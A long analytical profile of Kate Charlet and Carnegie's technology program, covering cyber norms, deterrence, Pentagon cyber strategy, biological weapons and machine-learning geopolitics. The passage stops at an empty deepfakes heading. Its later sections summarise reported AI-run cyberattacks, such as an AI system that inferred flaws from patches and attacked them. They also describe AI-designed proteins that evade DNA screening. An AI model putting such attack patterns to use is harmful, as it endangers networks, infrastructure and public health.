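# Kate Charlet and Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program

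## How the program began, 2015 to 2017

The Technology and International Affairs Program is a research program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy institute in Washington. Its researchers study how new technologies affect security and relations between states. Carnegie set up the program in 2017 to cover cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Katherine (Kate) Charlet became its first director that July, after a decade at the Pentagon and the White House.

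Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, founded the Carnegie Endowment in 1910 with a gift of $10 million. By 2018 it had about 120 people working at centers in Washington, Moscow, Beirut, Brussels, Beijing and New Delhi. Its president, William J. Burns, wrote in its *Annual Report 2018* that it does not promote "an institutional policy agenda". The endowment prints a notice beneath its press releases that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views in them belong to their authors.

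Strictly speaking, the program had no views of its own on hacking or biological weapons. Charlet and her colleagues had their own views, and each was responsible for the work he or she signed. A director has some say over subjects and hiring but is not responsible for a colleague's conclusions. Carnegie is sometimes less strict about this distinction. In the same annual report, its staff wrote of "Carnegie's proposal" that the G20, the group of large economies, should declare cyber attacks on financial stability unacceptable. That idea came from the cyber team's work on the financial system.

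### The cyber work that came first

The oldest part of the program began three years before Charlet arrived. In July 2014 the Hewlett Foundation, a California philanthropy, gave Carnegie $150,000 to spend a year studying whether international guidelines on the use of offensive cyber weapons were desirable and feasible. According to the grant record, the Hewlett Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2014), the work would start in the United States by identifying the people and institutions who would have to take part. An 18-month follow-on grant, recorded in the Hewlett Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, paid for Carnegie to study which restraints would be meaningful and still acceptable to the leading states.

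In October 2015 Carnegie hired Tim Maurer to help lead what it called its new cyber policy project. Maurer came from New America, another think tank, where he had run a project on cybersecurity norms. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Appoints Expert for New Cyberpolicy Initiative* (2015), he was to work with George Perkovich, a vice president for studies, and Ariel Levite, then a nonresident senior associate. The project became the Cyber Policy Initiative, and by 2017 Levite and Maurer were directing it together.

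Its first subject was norms for offensive cyber operations. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it appears in a treaty. ChinaFile's *Tim Maurer*, an online profile, gives the example of a 2015 commitment by the United States and China that neither government would conduct or support the theft of intellectual property by hacking. No court enforces such a commitment. By early 2017 Chinese theft had reportedly fallen but not stopped, according to the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017), a report from a federal committee that advises the US defense secretary.

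Also in 2015, a United Nations group of government experts described cyber norms as voluntary and non-binding, and added that they do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits. Healey and Maurer quote this passage in a paper for Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, and remark that "norms" had taken on a slightly different meaning in the cybersecurity debate. Under the experts' definition, a state that breaks a norm may not have broken any law, but it loses trust and perhaps the other side's restraint. In *What It'll Take to Forge Peace in Cyberspace* (March 2017), Maurer and Healey wrote that governments had only just begun a serious conversation on the subject, and that global consensus would need much wider attention.

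The next month Hewlett gave the norms project a further $600,000 over two years. By then the task was practical. The Hewlett Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2017) describes Carnegie as working out a process by which states might adopt limits on cyber weapons, alone, in pairs or in larger groups. When Charlet took up her post that summer, the cyber work already had two directors, a steady funder and three years of research.

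### What Charlet brought from government

Charlet earned a bachelor's degree in molecular biology at Princeton and a master's in strategic studies at Johns Hopkins. According to her Carnegie biography, *Katherine Charlet*, she researched science and security at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, led Pentagon teams on Afghanistan, and served as director for strategic planning at the National Security Council before she turned to cyber policy. Her last government post was acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. The holder of that office sets the department's policy and strategy for cyberspace and oversees their implementation, according to *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy*, from the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called. Charlet's job also included developing cyber capabilities and expanding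 cyber relationships with other countries.

Carnegie also credited her with "senior advisory roles" on two Defense Science Board task forces and on the presidential Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, which reported in December 2016. According to the board's membership lists, Charlet was one of two executive secretaries from the Pentagon's policy office on the Task Force on Cyber Deterrence, which had two co-chairs and thirteen members. She was one of five government advisors on the second panel, according to the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber as a Strategic Capability* (2018). That panel met monthly from October 2016 to September 2017, so its last meetings took place after she moved to Carnegie, though the board still listed her under her Pentagon office. The panel's full report is classified. Carnegie did not explain what she did for the presidential commission.

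She was not a member of either task force, so their recommendations are not evidence of her opinions. They are still a good guide to the debate she was working in, and they contain most of the vocabulary of her later field.

The deterrence panel started from the premise that an attacker holds back if it expects to lose more than it gains. Deterrence by denial reduces the expected gains. If a utility can restore power within minutes, for example, a hacker who wants a long blackout has little reason to try. Deterrence by punishment, which the panel called cost imposition, increases the expected losses through measures such as sanctions or a counterattack. The Defense Science Board wanted both. Punishment requires the defender to identify the attacker, but better defenses do not, and they work against many adversaries at once.

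Attribution, which the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity defined as identifying the source of an attack or incident, can be slow, at least in public. In 2012 and 2013, attackers flooded the systems of Wall Street firms with traffic, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the campaign in March 2016.

Denial depends on resilience, the ability to keep working during an attack and to recover after it. The panel wanted military commands to plan and rehearse operations on degraded networks, so that troops and supplies would keep moving when the computers that schedule them failed.

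The panel judged that for at least the next five to ten years Russia and China would be able to attack American infrastructure faster than the United States could protect it. To deter them, Washington would have to rely on the threat of retaliation, which would not be credible if a cyber attack could disable the weapons behind it. The panel's main proposal was therefore a "thin line" of cyber, nuclear and conventional strike systems hardened enough to survive an all-out cyber attack. It thought denial should come first against Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups, with punishment in support. It conceded that some attackers would not respond to threats at all.

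The second panel favored offense more strongly. It called existing US strategy "stalled" and "self-limiting", and it wanted quicker approval for cyber operations, with more decisions left to the military's Cyber Command. This was in tension with the original purpose of a Carnegie project, which was to find limits on offensive cyber weapons. But the two camps overlapped somewhat. Jason Healey, Maurer's co-author on norms, sat on the deterrence panel, and the presidential commission urged the State Department to keep promoting peacetime norms with like-minded countries. An official in Charlet's position would have encountered both views well before she left government.

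### The July 2017 announcement

In March 2017 the Carnegie Endowment (2017) announced two new programs, one on technology and one on economics and strategy. It put Perkovich in charge of the technology program, which would "build on" the Cyber Policy Initiative and extend to artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Carnegie had therefore chosen these subjects some months before it named Charlet director. Denis McDonough, who had just finished four years as President Obama's chief of staff, was joining as a senior fellow.

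The Carnegie Endowment announced Charlet's appointment on July 17, 2017, in *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program*. Carnegie called her the "inaugural director", which is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that she founded the program. Carnegie said that she and Perkovich would lead the program. It would "continue to develop" the Cyber Policy Initiative, which Levite and Maurer still ran, and would "launch" new work in the other two fields, AI and biotechnology.

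The announcement's verbs distinguish what Charlet inherited from what Carnegie hired her to build. In cyber policy, she took over an established operation whose two directors stayed in place. In artificial intelligence and biotechnology, the announcement described only an intention. Carnegie named no one to run either initiative and gave no budget or date for them. Charlet's experience was deepest in cyber policy, the area that least needed building. Her degree in molecular biology gave her some footing in biotechnology, but nothing in the career Carnegie described was specifically about artificial intelligence.

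Charlet shared leadership of the program with Perkovich, who remained vice president for studies. Carnegie did not explain how the two would split decisions, so her position alone doesn't show how much credit she deserves for the program's later work. She might have contributed a good deal to a 2018 cyber paper, or Levite and Maurer's team might have produced it with little more from her than a director's support. The only way to tell is to check who signed it.

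In a short statement for the announcement, Charlet said she wanted to address questions of technology and international affairs in a way that "captures the promise of evolving technologies while mitigating their risks". Carnegie had described a similar aim in March, when it promised to help "maximize the benefits and minimize the risks of innovation". The aim is so broad that hardly anyone would disagree with it.

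It means more for dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Laboratory methods for altering a virus are the standard example. A researcher can use them to develop a vaccine, and someone else can use much the same methods to make the virus more dangerous. A government that bans the methods gives up the vaccine, but ignoring them does nothing to prevent a weapon. Policy therefore has to fall between the two, for example by controlling who gets access to the materials, or through agreements between states and ways to verify them.

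With those last questions, risk becomes a matter of international security. If a hacker shuts down a power grid, a domestic regulator will want to know why the utility had not fixed its software. A defense official will ask which government was behind the attack and how to deter another without starting a war. A diplomat will ask whether rivals could agree not to attack each other's grids. In March, the Carnegie Endowment had attributed the problem to innovation moving faster than the rules, norms and strategies that might govern it. The international security approach suits threats that cross borders and involve rival states, but it is less useful for domestic harms such as faulty products.

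A year later, a profile in the Carnegie Endowment's 2018 annual report described Charlet's work more concretely. It said she was developing strategies against weaponized pathogens and against hackers in federal networks, and working on cyber threats to nuclear stability, conflict between major powers in cyberspace and the geopolitical implications of artificial intelligence. An annual report is partly a fundraising document, so the profile's praise for her as one of her generation's "most innovative voices" needs some discounting. The list of topics is more useful, and it presents even artificial intelligence as a question about relations between states.

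Carnegie was also entering a field that already had competitors. On the day of Charlet's appointment, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, named Paul Scharre director of its Technology and National Security Program, whose work was to include artificial intelligence and autonomy. Scharre had a predecessor in the job (CNAS 2017), so that program was older than Carnegie's.

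### Money, staff and the California office

The public record of the program's resources is thin and mostly concerns cyber policy. In November 2018 the Hewlett Foundation made the largest grant on record, $2 million over two years for the Cyber Policy Initiative. Hewlett's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2018) lists recruitment, public events, a podcast and explanatory videos as uses for the money. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) announced the grant that December, described the initiative as part of the program, and committed to raising matching funds, but named no other donor. Together with grants in 2014 and 2017, this brought Hewlett's support for Carnegie's cyber work to at least $2.75 million.

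Carnegie as a whole spent about $36.4 million on operations in the year to June 2018. The new grant, at $1 million a year, equaled a little under 3 percent of that. Carnegie's accounts for that year have no separate line for the program. The grants it singled out in the report included Hewlett's and one from the technology company Cisco for cybersecurity, but none for artificial intelligence or biotechnology. General funds may have covered those initiatives, or a donor whose gift Carnegie listed without a purpose, but on this evidence funding for the established work is easier to trace than funding for the new initiatives.

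The program's staff numbers are also hard to establish. Carnegie's announcements and biographies include a few names (Charlet, Perkovich, Levite, Maurer, McDonough and Charlotte Stanton) but no headcount. The annual report's chapter on technology and international affairs includes nuclear weapons research, although Carnegie had a separate Nuclear Policy Program. Counting everyone in that chapter as Charlet's staff would overstate the size of her program.

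Stanton's role is the clearest sign that the program grew beyond cyber policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Charlotte Stanton* describes her as the first director of its Silicon Valley office and a fellow in the program, focused on artificial intelligence. She had earlier held research posts at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Institution for Science. The office's opening date is unclear. Hewlett called it new in November 2018 and expected it to help the cyber team reach people in the region. Carnegie's annual report for that year mentions a Silicon Valley team with whom Charlet worked closely, but its map of global centers omits the office, which was probably small. It is easy to confuse with Carnegie California, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) launched in Palo Alto in June 2023 as its "new West Coast office and program".

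## Cyber conflict and biological weapons, 2018

In 2018, her first full year at Carnegie, Charlet published at least five pieces under her own name, four on cyber policy and one on biological weapons.

### The Pentagon's new strategy

In September 2018 the Pentagon released a summary of a new cyber strategy, which replaced one from 2015. Charlet made ten points about the document in *The Pentagon's Cyber Strategy*, published in The Cipher Brief.

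The phrase "defend forward" caused the most argument. It meant that military hackers would work outside the United States to disrupt hostile activity near its source, before it reached American networks. Charlet thought this should surprise nobody, because the 2015 strategy had already given the military a role in defending the nation in cyberspace. She considered the new phrase an evolution of that idea that was easier to understand. American forces operate abroad in every other domain, while the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI have the main responsibility at home.

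Charlet cared far more about when operations took place than where. The Pentagon had long debated whether to prepare cyber operations only for a crisis or to use them also in the gray area between peace and armed conflict. The new strategy called for using them in day-to-day competition. If a foreign intelligence service spent years stealing designs from American defense contractors, no single theft would justify a war, but together the thefts could erase the United States' technical lead. Under the new approach, Cyber Command could disrupt the thieves' servers while the thefts were under way. Charlet agreed with the change because the harm from low-level campaigns accumulates. But frequent operations also mean more mistakes and perhaps less stability over time, and a force occupied with daily operations might underprepare for a major conflict.

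In government, Charlet had felt the department's frustration at how hard it was to take "even reasonable actions" in its own defense. Since then she had worried that "the pendulum would swing too far in the other direction" and that frustration would lead to ill-considered operations. She still supported the strategy, with reservations. She called it "bold, even hawkish", excused some "chest-thumping", and agreed that the American position in cyberspace was untenable.

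Most of her criticism concerned omissions. The strategy made operating under cyber attack a top objective for the military, but it did not call for the bolder, well-funded resilience measures that the Defense Science Board had recommended in 2017. She found it "uninspired" on allies and cited the governments that had jointly blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack, as an example of what partnerships could do. On norms, she welcomed the Pentagon's support for a peacetime ban on damaging civilian infrastructure but called it insufficient, especially when reports suggested that commanders were getting more freedom to act. She also asked how the Pentagon would deal with small actors who are less inhibited, harder to deter and equipped with AI-driven hacking tools, a question the public summary barely addressed.

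### A Chinese view, and an American answer

The strategy named China and Russia as the main competitors, and Charlet advised readers to watch how China reacted. An early reaction came from Lyu Jinghua, a former colonel in China's army and a visiting scholar with the Cyber Policy Initiative in Charlet's own program. Lyu wrote for the website Lawfare as an analyst, not as a spokeswoman for Beijing.

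Lyu (2018), in *A Chinese Perspective on the Pentagon's Cyber Strategy*, saw a significant shift where Charlet had seen an evolution, partly because they started from different baselines. Charlet compared "defend forward" with the 2015 mission of defending the nation, while Lyu compared it with "active cyber defense", the 2011 strategy's term for stopping intrusions into the Pentagon's own networks. By Lyu's comparison, the mission had spread to foreign territory, threats below armed conflict and probably civilian networks on which the military depends. Lyu also noted that the new strategy had dropped earlier language about mitigating risks and controlling escalation.

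Her central argument was about the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety, others feel threatened and do the same, and the first state ends up less safe. She wrote that China's stated doctrine is to strike only after an attack, whereas the Pentagon now wanted to preempt. She recommended that the United States begin with self-restraint, which might lead to mutual restraint and eventually to treaties. She cited as a precedent the 2015 understanding between Presidents Obama and Xi on commercial hacking.

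The law professor Robert Chesney (2018), in *An American Perspective on a Chinese Perspective*, granted that the policy increased the risk of escalation. He objected that Lyu had left out the reasons for it, such as Russia's 2016 hacking campaign, Iran's attacks on the financial sector and North Korea's on Sony. Foreign hackers were already inside American networks, so in his view Washington was responding to a contest it had not started. His narrower point, which seems stronger, was that much of the norm-building Lyu cited protects particular targets, such as nuclear plants and the financial system. Defend forward would mostly affect the hackers' own servers, which those norms do not cover.

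Lyu (2018), in *What Really Matters in 'Defending Forward'?*, replied that no country was innocent and asked what sort of attack would trigger an American response. She also asked whether Washington would notify a foreign government before entering its networks in response to a private hacker who worked there without that government's support. If not, she asked, how would the government know that it was not itself under attack? Another question was how the United States would keep its tools from spreading. Stuxnet, the worm released against Iran's nuclear program, exploited several flaws in Microsoft Windows, and years later one of them was still the most widely exploited software bug in the world. These practical questions are harder to dismiss than her account of Chinese restraint, because they matter whoever started the conflict.

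Charlet shared Chesney's reasons for acting and some of Lyu's fear that frequent action might lead to a spiral of attacks. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined cyber operations from 2000 to 2016, before the new strategy, and found that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. That counts against both Lyu's fear and the hope that hitting back makes rivals stop.

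### Indictments and federal networks

Charlet (2018) returned to consequences for attackers at the end of the year in *How the U.S. Approach to Cyber Conflict Evolved in 2018*, an article for World Politics Review. She counted one Justice Department announcement of indictments of foreigners for state-linked hacking in 2014 and at least eight in 2018. The count measures prosecutors' effort, and she did not present it as proof of success. She wrote that indictments do not usually change a government's policy and that judging their real effect would take more data. Over time, they might make it harder to recruit hackers, since talented young people may not want to give up travel to the United States and Europe.

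Charlet was more encouraged by joint attribution. When Washington publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony hack in 2014, such accusations against states were unusual. In 2018 governments named culprits more readily and did so jointly. She concluded that attribution was increasingly possible, "if often slow", and that a state that makes a public accusation is more likely to follow it with other measures.

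Charlet's longest work of 2018 was *Understanding Federal Cybersecurity*, a primer on cyber defense at home that Harvard's Belfer Center published in April. She described a system of more than 100 civilian agencies, each managing its own risk and choosing its own security. An agency can fit its defenses to its work, which is useful because what suits a tax office may not suit a weather service, but a badly run agency can stay weak for years. A central authority could impose a common standard, but it could also keep agencies from developing quick solutions of their own. Charlet saw drawbacks to both approaches and did not call for full centralization.

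Charlet wanted the federal government to make better use of the central powers it already had. Since 2014, the Department of Homeland Security had been able to order other agencies to take specific security steps. In *Government in the Crosshairs*, a list of nine recommendations based on the primer, Charlet (2018) noted that the department had used this power only six times and urged it to plan when and why it would use it again.

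She also wanted agencies to identify the functions they must keep running before looking at the computers. A list of the most valuable systems can miss an ordinary server that, say, an immigration office needs to process applications. Some functions might need protection against even the most capable attacker. Others might be impossible to secure fully against Russia or China, so the government would have to rely on deterring those countries. Charlet cited the Defense Science Board's similar reasoning about weapons.

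Congress had provided $100 million for modernizing old systems in 2018, though the Obama administration had roughly estimated the cost at $3.1 billion. Charlet told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that a 30-day security "sprint" in 2015 had shown what agencies could do with modest goals and firm deadlines.

Later events support her concern about fragmentation. Inkstick's *How Vulnerable Is the United States to Cyber Attacks?* describes a study of major incidents at SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare. The study attributed the poor response to overlapping jurisdictions and policy gaps. But Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare are private companies, so the study is only indirect evidence on how to run the government's own networks.

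### Hacking with artificial intelligence since 2018

Charlet's question about AI-driven hacking tools became urgent some years later. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 27 reported attacks from 2024 in which the attackers used or probably used AI, 80 from 2025, and 177 from 2026 up to November 17. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases and in 79 of the 2026 cases. The database counts published reports, so some of the rise may come from closer attention.

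Small actors have gained a good deal from these tools. One attacker seeking money used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system studied new security patches, inferred which flaws they fixed and attacked without human direction. The stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts identified the hackers as Russian speakers from comments in the code but named no group or government, which fits Charlet's remark about the pace of attribution.

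Her emphasis on small actors now looks too narrow, because states have taken up the same methods. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese-backed group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations. According to MSSP Alert, a trade publication, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes campaigns against government, police and infrastructure since at least October 2026, in which people still chose the targets. Microsoft connected one of the tools involved, an open-source program called ARTEX, to a group aligned with the Chinese state. In several attacks, that group gained privileged access to an organization's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

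ARTEX also shows how hard these tools are to contain. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub came down on October 8, 2026. A later count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed online, 7,596 of which first appeared after that date, although some belonged to researchers. Because anyone can copy the program, threatening one government does little to contain it.

Defense looks more promising, at least in principle. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency says that the new tools change the tempo of attacks but not the technique. Attackers use familiar methods against familiar flaws, but faster and on more targets at once. The routine parts of Charlet's advice, such as replacing old systems and holding agencies to basic security, therefore still apply, but defenders have less time to carry them out, and some have already fallen behind. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks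 with AI agents in November 2026, and The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. In 2018 Charlet hoped that automation would give defenders the advantage, though her primer warned that it would also bring new threats.

### Why states gave up biological weapons

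Deterrence by denial underlies much of Charlet's cyber advice and is also central to her one long piece on biotechnology. In *The New Killer Pathogens*, an April essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Charlet (2018) considered whether gene editing might tempt governments to revive biological weapons programs or start new ones. A system called CRISPR had recently made gene editing, which alters an organism's DNA, much quicker and more accurate.

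She began with why states had lost interest in biological weapons. Only six countries have admitted to having programs since 1945, although the evidence is good enough to suspect a dozen or more. The weapons appealed to states because they were cheap, they required the same equipment as medical research, and an attack could pass for a natural outbreak. But they acted too slowly to be much use on a battlefield, vaccines could reduce their effect, and the weather could ruin an attack. They could also harm the side that used them. Japan's germ attacks on China in the late 1930s and early 1940s killed at least tens of thousands of Chinese by most estimates, and probably well over a thousand Japanese. Britain stopped developing offensive weapons in the late 1950s, partly after disappointing tests. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, in part because he was unsure that it added to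 national security.

On this account, governments gave up biological weapons largely because they were poor weapons. A technology that made them better could therefore lead governments to reverse that decision, and Charlet described how gene editing might do that.

Charlet took seriously the possibility that gene editing could make biological weapons more lethal. An edited pathogen might spread faster, cause worse disease or resist treatment. But older genetic engineering could already produce such changes with more effort, so she was unsure whether the improvement would be enough to prompt new weapons programs. Still, she noted that in 2012 Vladimir Putin had hinted to his defense minister that Russia should plan for weapons based on new principles, including genetics.

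Charlet thought targeted biological weapons were a more remote threat. No one could yet make a virus that would harm only one person, and a government that wants to assassinate someone has easier methods. A weapon against an ethnic group would be hard to design and test, and it would probably harm many people outside the group. She still wanted governments to watch for such weapons, because Rhodesia and apartheid South Africa had explored biological weapons in racial conflicts.

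She thought other observers had exaggerated how much gene editing would affect the secrecy and cost of biological weapons. Hiding a program had never been very difficult, so gene editing would change little. Biological weapons were also already much cheaper than nuclear ones. One scientist estimated in 2014 that a job that used to take 18 months and $20,000 now took three weeks and $3,000, but editing a pathogen is only one step, and producing and delivering a weapon would cost about as much as before.

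She did not think any of these changes was decisive alone. Together, she argued, they might not sway a major power but could lead "rogue and small states" to reconsider biological weapons. This is the least developed step in the essay, since she had just played down the importance of cost and then counted lower cost among the changes that might persuade these states. The argument is still plausible, because a state with a large nuclear arsenal gains little from a slightly better biological weapon, while a poor and isolated state has fewer alternatives and might gain more.

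### Norms, benefits and defenses

Charlet saw the norm against using biological weapons as the main restraint on them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and stockpiling, had 180 parties in 2018 but no serious means of enforcement. She accepted that the norm might not stop the worst governments, but it gives all the others a reason to punish them. A state that used such a weapon would become a pariah, and if North Korea or Syria did so, the United States and its allies would almost certainly respond with force.

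A violator could also lose access to new medicines, crops and manufacturing methods. This threat is weak against a country that never expected those benefits, so she wanted the developers of biotechnology to make it affordable and widely available. But the countries she worried about most were already under sanctions and cut off from much of the world economy, so they have the least to lose. With them, her case depends mostly on the threat of force and better defenses.

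Her proposals for the convention were modest and did not include an inspection system. The convention's members had agreed since 1986 that the ban covers new technologies, and in December 2017 they had arranged a series of discussions on the risks. She suggested that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council lead a joint statement promising to use gene editing only for peaceful purposes.

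Charlet called for stronger defenses. If edited pathogens could spread faster, countries would have to detect outbreaks sooner. They would also need new vaccines and treatments at short notice for new pathogens, and better ways to trace a disease to its source after a secret attack. In 2018 investigators could not necessarily tell whether anyone had edited a pathogen's genes. Charlet expected such defenses to deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed, and the same preparations help against natural epidemics. She therefore criticized a White House budget that cut $80 million from two disease programs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

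Elisabeth Eaves (2018), in *The new bio-weapon risks* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, agreed that no country was openly pursuing biological weapons but pointed out that defensive and offensive research can look much alike. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes its biotechnology work as defensive, but a rival may not believe it. The preparations Charlet wanted could themselves arouse suspicion, much as Lyu said of American cyber operations.

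### Biological weapons in 2025 and 2026

The US government now accuses more countries over biological weapons than it did when Charlet wrote. The 2018 edition of the State Department's annual compliance report covered only Russia under the biological convention, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). A later edition (U.S. State Department, 2025) has sections on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. It says North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports the department's concern that China's military is using artificial intelligence in biological research with possible weapons uses. China says it complies with the convention and has never had an active program, according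 to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

The State Department dates North Korea's capability to at least the 1960s, long before CRISPR, so a longer list does not prove that gene editing has revived state programs. But North Korea is the kind of state Charlet had in mind. If the American assessment is right, it has continued its program despite decades of norms and sanctions.

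A dispute over laboratories in Ukraine supports Eaves's point. In June 2026, Russia's defense ministry said newly declassified American documents supported its claim of military research at US-funded sites there, according to the Chinese state media report *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (Xinhua, 2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories that studied the organisms that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories study the same organisms, so the map alone does not show that anyone was making a weapon.

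An inspection system might help to settle such accusations, but the convention still has no independent body to check on its 189 parties, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. A working group that met in Geneva in August 2025 had compliance and verification among its seven topics, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) concluded that governments' response to gene editing and synthetic biology still fell far short of the danger.

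Artificial intelligence is the largest change since Charlet's essay, which does not discuss it. Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, describes work from October 2025 in which Microsoft researchers found that AI could design dangerous proteins that evade the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that the cost and skill needed for a biological weapon have fallen for nearly a century and are set to fall faster.

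This challenges her decision to concentrate on states. Charlet knew that gene editing increased the risk from terrorists, but she thought state programs were more dangerous because they could also set off arms races and wars. A brief from the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, argues that the convention rests on an outdated assumption that states are the main developers of biological weapons, when AI can give individuals some of the same knowledge. Charlet's point about cost is a partial answer, since turning a computer design into a working weapon still takes much more work. But norms between governments do little to restrain a lone attacker, so detection and treatment matter more. Recent proposals from the Belfer Center, which are similar to hers, would combine wastewater monitoring, hospital data and genetic sequencing to catch outbreaks early, and would secure vaccine factories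 in advance.

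## Artificial intelligence, deepfakes and encryption, 2018 to 2019

Charlet wrote her main pieces of 2018 alone, but in 2019 she worked mostly with others, which makes it harder to tell which ideas were hers. She and five others wrote a paper on the economics of artificial intelligence, and she and one co-author wrote a plan to help election campaigns deal with fake videos. She was also one of 21 named members of a working group on encryption.

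### Who gains from machine learning

In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, so programmers do not have to write every rule. In *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics*, Stanton, Lung and colleagues (2019) asked which countries stood to profit from it. Charlotte Stanton, the head of Carnegie's Silicon Valley office, was listed first of the six authors, and Charlet was listed last, after Steve Weber, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper cited estimates that artificial intelligence already contributed about $2 trillion to the world economy and could add as much as $16 trillion by 2030.

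They treated machine learning as a value chain, the series of steps by which companies turn raw material into a product. Its five stages are data collection, data storage, data preparation, algorithm training and application development. For each stage, they looked for an existing figure that could stand in for a country's share of the work.

They measured data collection by the number of people with mobile devices, since phones and tablets record so much of what people do. China had 1.22 billion users and India had 0.44 billion. The American market was almost full, with about 97 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 users, while Africa had about 30 and plenty of room to grow.

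The paper used the number of hyperscale data centers, which run thousands of servers each, as a proxy for storage. About 40 percent of them were in the United States or belonged to American companies. China, Japan and Britain together had another 20 percent. These centers use a lot of electricity, and the paper cited Brazil as an example of a country that won a small share of the market because its power was cheap.

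Preparing data takes engineers, who clean up the raw data, and less skilled labelers, who sort examples by hand. Labelers might mark photographs of faces as male or female, for instance, so that an algorithm can learn the difference. The paper used graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as a proxy for the engineers. China produced 4.7 million of them in 2016 and India 2.6 million, compared with just over half a million in the United States. For the labelers, it used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. In 2018, 75 percent of these workers were in the United States and 16 percent were in India.

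Training algorithms takes skilled people and specialized chips. China held the most machine learning patents, but the United States had 28,031 families of highly cited patents and China had 691. American companies sold every graphics processor, the main type of chip for this work, in 2017 and 2018. They sold 96 percent of a second type, field-programmable gate arrays, in 2016. But factories in Taiwan, South Korea and China made about 80 percent of both types in 2016, and Taiwan made three times as many as the other two combined.

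The last stage, application development, turns predictions into products such as a voice assistant or a video recommender. The proxy for this stage was each region's share of mobile app developers, which was 33 percent for Asia and the Pacific, 30 percent for Europe and 29 percent for North America.

These figures show roughly where the inputs were, but not who profited from them. An Indian phone user adds to India's total even if the data go to a company in California. Stanton and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with American-owned data centers abroad, where it may be unclear who can use the data. The figures are rough partly because many science graduates never work with data and Mechanical Turk is only one company's marketplace. The five stages also can't be combined into a national score, because Stanton and colleagues did not know which stage creates the most value and left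 that question to later researchers.

The paper sorted countries into three groups. China and the United States were "fast movers", investing in most or all of the chain. "Moderate movers" had picked particular stages, with Germany, Japan and Taiwan investing in equipment, and Australia and South Korea in research and education. Most developing countries were "slow starters". The grouping measures how widely a country invests, not how hard it would be to replace, so although Taiwan made well over half of the essential chips by the paper's numbers, it was in the same group as Australia.

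The authors feared that very unequal gains could cause widespread instability, but they said little about how. Two months later, Weber and Stanton (2019) gave a fuller account in *The World Isn't Ready for AI to Upend the Global Economy*, an interview on Carnegie's website. They said that trade in manufactured goods had narrowed the gap between rich and poor countries over the previous few decades, which had been stabilizing. Machine learning could widen the gap again, since early leaders gain data, talent and money that help them stay ahead. Countries with no hope of catching up might decide to disrupt or attack the leaders.

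In the October interview, Weber and Stanton were also much more pessimistic about what poor countries could do. The August paper had suggested that these countries start with data collection and labeling, since sorting images does not require English. Weber and Stanton now called labeling "extremely low-value-add work" that people could do anywhere and that taught them little about designing algorithms. The two positions are compatible, because a job can be easy to get without teaching much. But the paper had presented labeling as a source of hope, and its own figures gave that hope little support, since three quarters of Mechanical Turk workers were American even though the work needs only a computer and a connection. Charlet signed the paper but did not take part in the interview, so it is not clear whether she shared the later doubts.

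The figures on chips remain the most relevant. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which it could do because American companies design the leading chips, even though other countries make them. Weber and Stanton had expected governments to try something similar. They thought no one could contain the basic science of machine learning, but that a government could limit access to specialized hardware. The figures also point to an American weakness, because the United States dominated chip sales but depended on factories in Taiwan, which China claims.

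### Preparing campaigns for deepfakes

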